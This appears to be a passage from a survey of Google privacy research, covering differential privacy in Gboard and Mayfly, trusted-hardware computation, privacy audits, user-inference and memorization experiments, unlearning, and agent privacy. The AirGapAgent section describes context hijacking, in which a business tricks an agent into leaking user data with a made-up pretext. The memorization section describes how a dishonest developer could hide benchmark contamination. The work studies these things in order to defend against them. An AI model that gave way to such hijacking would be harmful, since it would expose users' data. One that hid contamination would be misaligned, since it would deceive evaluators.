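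At the end of each week, a phone summarizes its trips and uploads the totals. The server adds them to other phones' totals in memory and stores only sums over thousands of devices. It later adds Laplace noise to these sums and discards any too small to be reliable.

The main difficulty was that the noise had to be large enough to hide the largest contribution any device could make. One flight can cover more distance than months of walking, so noise large enough to hide a flight would obscure the walking statistics. Phones therefore divide each figure by a typical large value for that mode of travel and cap the combined result. The server reverses the scaling after adding noise. Without this scaling, Google would have needed an ε above 16 to reach the accuracy it wanted.

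The weekly guarantee covers everything a device contributes in one week, however many trips that includes. The permitted factor is e², or about 7.4. The same limit applies to a single visit to a clinic even if Google publishes weekly results for a year, because the visit affects only one week's release.

A habit is much less protected. If a device contributes every week, someone's regular commute can affect 52 releases a year, and the weekly losses add up to an ε of 104. The exact composition theorem barely lowers this total, which is still about 104 at a δ of one in a million. An ε that large guarantees practically no privacy. The true leakage is probably much smaller, since the commute is mixed with many other people's trips, but the weekly figure alone does not prove this.

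The guarantee also depends on trust in Google. Bian and colleagues assume that server administrators cannot inspect the server's memory, and note that Mayfly does not itself require analysts to use differential privacy.

### Moving the computation into trusted hardware

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage et al., 2024), which Kairouz wrote with thirteen others, aims to remove the need for this trust. It considers an operator who actively cheats, for example by running the same analysis many times to average away the noise, or by surrounding one real phone with fake ones. If 999 fake phones all report zero, secure aggregation returns the real phone's value. Adding noise on the phones does not solve this, because fake phones can leave out their share.

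Their solution uses trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated parts of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program they are running. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, a white paper that Kairouz co-wrote, had already suggested that this hardware might play a larger role in keyboard features based on generative AI. In the current version of the design, data passes through the following steps:

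1. The phone checks that a public log lists both the software of a key service, which runs in trusted hardware, and a policy naming the programs that may process the data.
2. It encrypts its data, attaches the policy and uploads both.
3. The key service gives the decryption key only to trusted hardware that is running a program named in the policy. It also records past use, so the operator cannot repeat an analysis beyond the permitted number of times.
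4. The program combines the uploads and adds noise, and only the noisy result leaves the hardware.

Fake phones no longer help the operator, because the program adds enough noise to protect a real user even if every other participant is fake.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Google uses to learn how people use generative AI tools. Kairouz is an author, but not one of the four primary authors. A language model inside the trusted hardware converts each upload, such as a transcript, into structured data. The system then counts the results across many uploads and adds noise. Outsiders can verify that the noise is added, but the policy does not fix exactly what the language model extracts from each upload. The privacy guarantee applies to each upload separately, so it is weaker for someone who contributes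 many.

*Urania* (2025) approaches the same question differently, grouping chatbot conversations with a differentially private algorithm and having a language model summarize each group. Privacy therefore does not depend on the language model removing personal details correctly. Google researchers later applied the method to image generation, where restrictions on users' images ruled out direct analysis, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

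On 2 October 2026, Katharine Daly and Ramage announced in a post that Google had extended the trusted-hardware system to model training. The accompanying paper builds directly on the 2024 design and the 2025 system that Kairouz co-wrote, but he is not an author and is not named in the acknowledgements.

Phones in the new system upload encrypted training data instead of adjustments, and the server does all the training inside trusted hardware. Because the server has every upload before training starts, it can space out each phone's contributions evenly. In one English model trained for 5,000 rounds, no phone's data appeared more than three times, compared with up to eight times in the older system. A successor to DP-FTRL, which replaces the binary tree with an optimized pattern of noise, takes advantage of this spacing.

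In a live Gboard test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new English model did as well as the existing one on measures such as typing speed. Its ρ was 0.215 instead of 0.641, so ε fell by a little under half. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The change was partly meant to allow much larger models, but the system has so far trained only models of up to 10 million parameters.

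### Who must be trusted now

Users must now trust the companies that make the chips, an objection that Eichner and colleagues accept in part. They argue that privacy fails only if the hardware's protections fail and someone on the operator's side also exploits the failure. Their analysis excludes physical attacks on the chips and side channels such as timing and memory access patterns, which can reveal information about encrypted data. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker and the operator do not collude.

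In the 2019 survey, Avent and colleagues strongly preferred sending adjustments to trusted hardware over sending raw training examples, because less would leak if the hardware failed. The 2026 system sends the training examples, so an attacker who broke its protection could read text that people had typed. The older system would have exposed only adjustments computed from that text, but a dishonest operator could inspect them without breaking any hardware, unless secure aggregation was in use.

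Eichner and colleagues propose adding a second layer of protection by combining trusted hardware with secure multi-party computation, the family of cryptographic methods that includes secure aggregation, so that a flaw in the chips would not be enough to expose anyone's data. The 2026 system does not yet do this. Daly and colleagues mention secure aggregation and its successor, Willow, only as parts of the older system, and their plans for future work do not include adding either to the new one. They rely instead on public logs, open-source programs and decryption keys that expire, and they acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations.

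## Experiments on what models leak and retain

The guarantees for Gboard and Mayfly are upper limits on leakage, because a proof has to cover the worst possible data and an attacker who sees everything the algorithm releases. A proof also applies only to the algorithm as written, so a programming error can break the guarantee unnoticed. From 2023 on, Kairouz co-wrote several papers that test models by experiment.

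### Privacy audits

In a privacy audit, testers play the attacker. They guess from a model whether certain data went into it, and count their false alarms and misses. The inequality from Kairouz's composition paper then turns the two error rates into a lower limit on the privacy loss:

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − P_FA) / P_MD),

and the same with the two errors swapped. If an attack has 5% false alarms and 20% misses, and δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8. Anyone who claims a smaller ε for that program is wrong. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might succeed.

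Auditors used to need thousands of training runs for a reliable privacy estimate, which is impractical in federated learning, where one run can take weeks. In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023), Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues audit a model during the run that trains it. They add fake participants, called canaries, that send random adjustments to the model.

The method relies on the fact that two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. Each canary's adjustment to a model with d parameters is a direction in d-dimensional space, and the auditor measures the cosine of the angle between that adjustment and the finished model. For a canary that took no part in training, this cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the auditor doesn't need a second training run for comparison. Taking part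 raises the cosine, and the more clearly the cosines of canaries that took part separate from those of canaries that didn't, the higher the estimated ε.

Andrew and colleagues tested this on a next-word model with 4.1 million parameters, trained on posts by 341,000 Stack Overflow users who each took part once. Adding 1,000 canaries lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The estimates depend strongly on what the attacker can see.

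| Proven ε | Estimated ε, attacker sees every round | Estimated ε, attacker sees only the final model |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (no noise added) | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 89 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 |

If an attacker starts with a 10% suspicion that someone took part, the final model could raise it to about 92% at ε = 4.60, but only to 16% at ε = 0.57. So a modest amount of noise seems to prevent most leakage from the final model, even where the proven guarantee is practically meaningless. The estimates rose sharply when canaries took part several times, which supports Google's practice of limiting how often a phone contributes.

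Andrew and colleagues warn that their estimate is not a formal bound and can err in either direction. The 382 in the second row must be too high, because it exceeds the proven limit of 300. For the final model in the last row, their separate 95% lower limit is 0.31. Strictly, the evidence places the true ε between 0.31 and 30. Other researchers at Google published a newer auditing method in June 2026.

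### Inferring whose text a model used

Companies often fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on specialized text such as customers' emails. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) studied whether an outsider could tell that a particular person's writing was part of that text. This fact alone can be sensitive, for example if everyone who contributed has the same rare disease.

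The attacker needs only a few samples of the person's writing and access to the probabilities the model assigns to text. The samples don't have to come from the training data. If fine-tuning has made the model unusually good at predicting this person's writing, the person probably contributed to the fine-tuning data.

Given one contributor and one non-contributor, the attack ranked the contributor higher 88% of the time for emails from the energy company Enron, 66% for news articles, with each website treated as a user, and 56% for Reddit comments. Guessing would achieve 50%. The Enron dataset has only 136 senders, so each supplied a large share of the text, and emails contain names and signatures. People who contribute a lot or write distinctively are the most exposed. Adding one short phrase to all of a user's Reddit comments raised the attack's success from 56% to 65%.

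The defences helped only partly:

- **Limiting each person's contribution** worked best. For artificial users added to the news data, success fell from 77% with 100 documents each to almost chance with five. This is practical only when there are many users.
- **Removing duplicates** from the news data lowered success from 66% to 59%.
- **Differential privacy for each email** lowered it from 88% to between 65% and 68% on the Enron data, but made the model noticeably worse. When the attacker tolerated only 1% false alarms, the attack found no fewer contributors than before.

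The last defence fell short because it protected one email at a time, while the median sender had 279 in the dataset. Gboard's device-level guarantee avoids this problem, but in 2023 such methods did not yet scale to large language models.

### Text that survives deletion

If a model repeats a long passage word for word, the natural conclusion is that the passage was in its training data, and that deleting it would stop the repetition. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this directly:

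1. They trained a language model on 33.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of educational web text.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. Their model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 passages.
3. They deleted these passages from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test.

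When they deleted only exact copies of the passages, the new model still completed up to 40% of them. Their strictest filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, and the model trained on the remaining data still completed about 1%. That filter removed 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for exact deletion.

Most of the passages that survived exact deletion had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data. A genealogy website, for instance, may use the same sentences for every surname, so deleting one family's page leaves the wording on the others. The passages that survived strict filtering were mainly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a deleted passage.

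These results come from fairly small models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and much of the memorized text was harmless. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the exact-deletion test on a different model, also found that many memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

The second experiment shows how someone could exploit the effect. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each, in some cases replacing about half the tokens with random ones. After brief further training on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the original. A dishonest developer could use this method to train a model on benchmark answers and still report no overlap with the test, since overlap checks usually look for matching runs of tokens.

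### The first NeurIPS unlearning competition

Machine unlearning methods are usually compared with retraining the model without the unwanted data, which takes too much computation to repeat for every deletion request. Kairouz helped organize a competition to find methods that need less computation, held from September to November 2023 in connection with the NeurIPS conference. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that 1,121 teams entered.

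The organizers supplied a model that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. In this scenario, some of the people in the training data had asked for their images to be deleted. Each team had to write an algorithm that made the model behave as if it had never been trained on those images, in roughly a fifth of the time retraining would take.

To score an entry, the organizers compared 512 models produced by the team's algorithm with 512 models retrained without the images. For each deleted face, they looked at how confident the models were in the correct age group and searched for the simple rule that best told the two sets apart. They converted that rule's error rates into an ε with the same inequality that auditors use. Here a small ε means that the unlearned models are hard to distinguish from retrained ones. Each additional 0.5 of ε halved the points for that face. The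 final score was

average points × (accuracy on the remaining training data) × (accuracy on new data),

with both accuracies measured relative to the retrained models.

Several leading entries beat the best published methods. Most first damaged the model, for example by resetting some of its layers, and then repaired it by training on the remaining data. The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the model's weights and also lost the most points for reduced accuracy.

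The comparison favoured the entrants because they had tuned their algorithms to this score. On a second dataset of handwritten characters, only some of their algorithms still beat the older methods after light adjustment. The evaluation also takes far more computation than the retraining these algorithms are meant to avoid. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore argue that a method is useful only if its performance carries over to new data without a full test each time.

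### The case against relying on unlearning

Even a perfect score would show only that a model behaves like one retrained without the data. The models in the deletion experiment were retrained in exactly that way, and they still produced some of the deleted text. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a paper later published at NeurIPS 2025, build a broader argument on this gap:

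1. **"Unlearning" now refers to two different goals.** One is to remove the influence of certain training data from a model. The other is to suppress certain content in its outputs.
2. **Removal works only on data that someone can identify.** Engineers cannot find and delete one example inside a trained model as they would a row in a database. They can retrain without specific images of Spiderman, but there is no clear list of everything that taught the model the idea of Spiderman.
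3. **Removal does not guarantee suppression.** The developers of the image generator CommonCanvas used only openly licensed pictures, yet it can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were personal photographs that showed the character.
4. **Suppression is not removal.** A filter can block an output while the data still influences the model, which may not satisfy a law that requires deletion. The filter may even need a copy of the information it blocks.
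5. **Neither controls what people do with the outputs.** A harmless detail about a chemical reaction may be the one thing a user still needs to make a toxic substance.

They conclude that unlearning alone cannot generally ensure that a model is safe or complies with copyright or privacy law. In copyright disputes, for example, courts decide case by case whether a work is too similar to another and whether its use is fair, and no unlearning algorithm can make those judgments.

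The strongest argument for imperfect unlearning is that the law often does not require a guarantee. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results within the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. If a person objects that a company used their data without consent, removing it may be a full remedy, even if the model can still produce something similar. Partial success is also useful. In the deletion experiment, removing exact copies stopped at least 60% of the repetitions while discarding almost no data. Retraining a large model for every request is unrealistic, so the practical alternative to imperfect unlearning may be to do nothing.

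Bogen and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest that regulators could ask for reasonable best efforts and not impose massive fines when a model still approximates the removed data. The remaining disagreement is about what counts as reasonable, and there is little evidence for setting a standard for generative models. Their argument against promises of complete removal is strong, but it does not follow that the technology is unlikely to improve much soon, as they also predict. That depends on future research.

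Kairouz is one of the paper's 37 authors but not one of the eight marked as first authors. His Google profile contains no statement of his own on unlearning.

### Personal data and AI agents

An AI agent that books appointments or fills in forms needs personal data while it is working, so protecting the training data is not enough. Adding noise does not help, since a restaurant cannot use a randomized phone number. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information in a given situation. For example, it is appropriate to share a medical history with a doctor but not with a restaurant.

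A dishonest business can trick an agent that considers context by inventing a situation in which sharing the user's data seems justified. In one example, it tells the agent that the data is needed to save the Earth from an alien invasion. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this context hijacking.

Their defence uses two language models. Before any contact with the business, the first model reads the user's request and selects only the data that the task requires. The second model talks to the business but sees only that data, so the business cannot persuade it to reveal anything else about the user. If the business asks for more, only the user can approve a change of task.

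In tests with Google's Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent protected 94% of the data it was supposed to withhold. A single hijacking message reduced this to 45%, while AirGapAgent still protected 97%. The remaining errors come from the first model's judgment about what a task requires, and there is no proven limit on them. The tests were also simple, with invented user profiles, neatly labelled fields, and conversations of one question and one answer.

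Real agents carry out long tasks with many tools and contacts. *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* (2026), which Kairouz's Google profile lists among his publications, calls for systems that understand social norms and act appropriately by design, and sets out open research problems for academia, government and industry. Helen Nissenbaum, who developed contextual integrity, is a co-author.

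Other work from 2026 shows that this goal is far off. According to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), there is still no way to write a privacy policy for an agent's entire task and guarantee its enforcement from start to finish. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that contextual integrity and the idea of consent were both developed for bounded, predictable systems and need rethinking before they can apply to agents.
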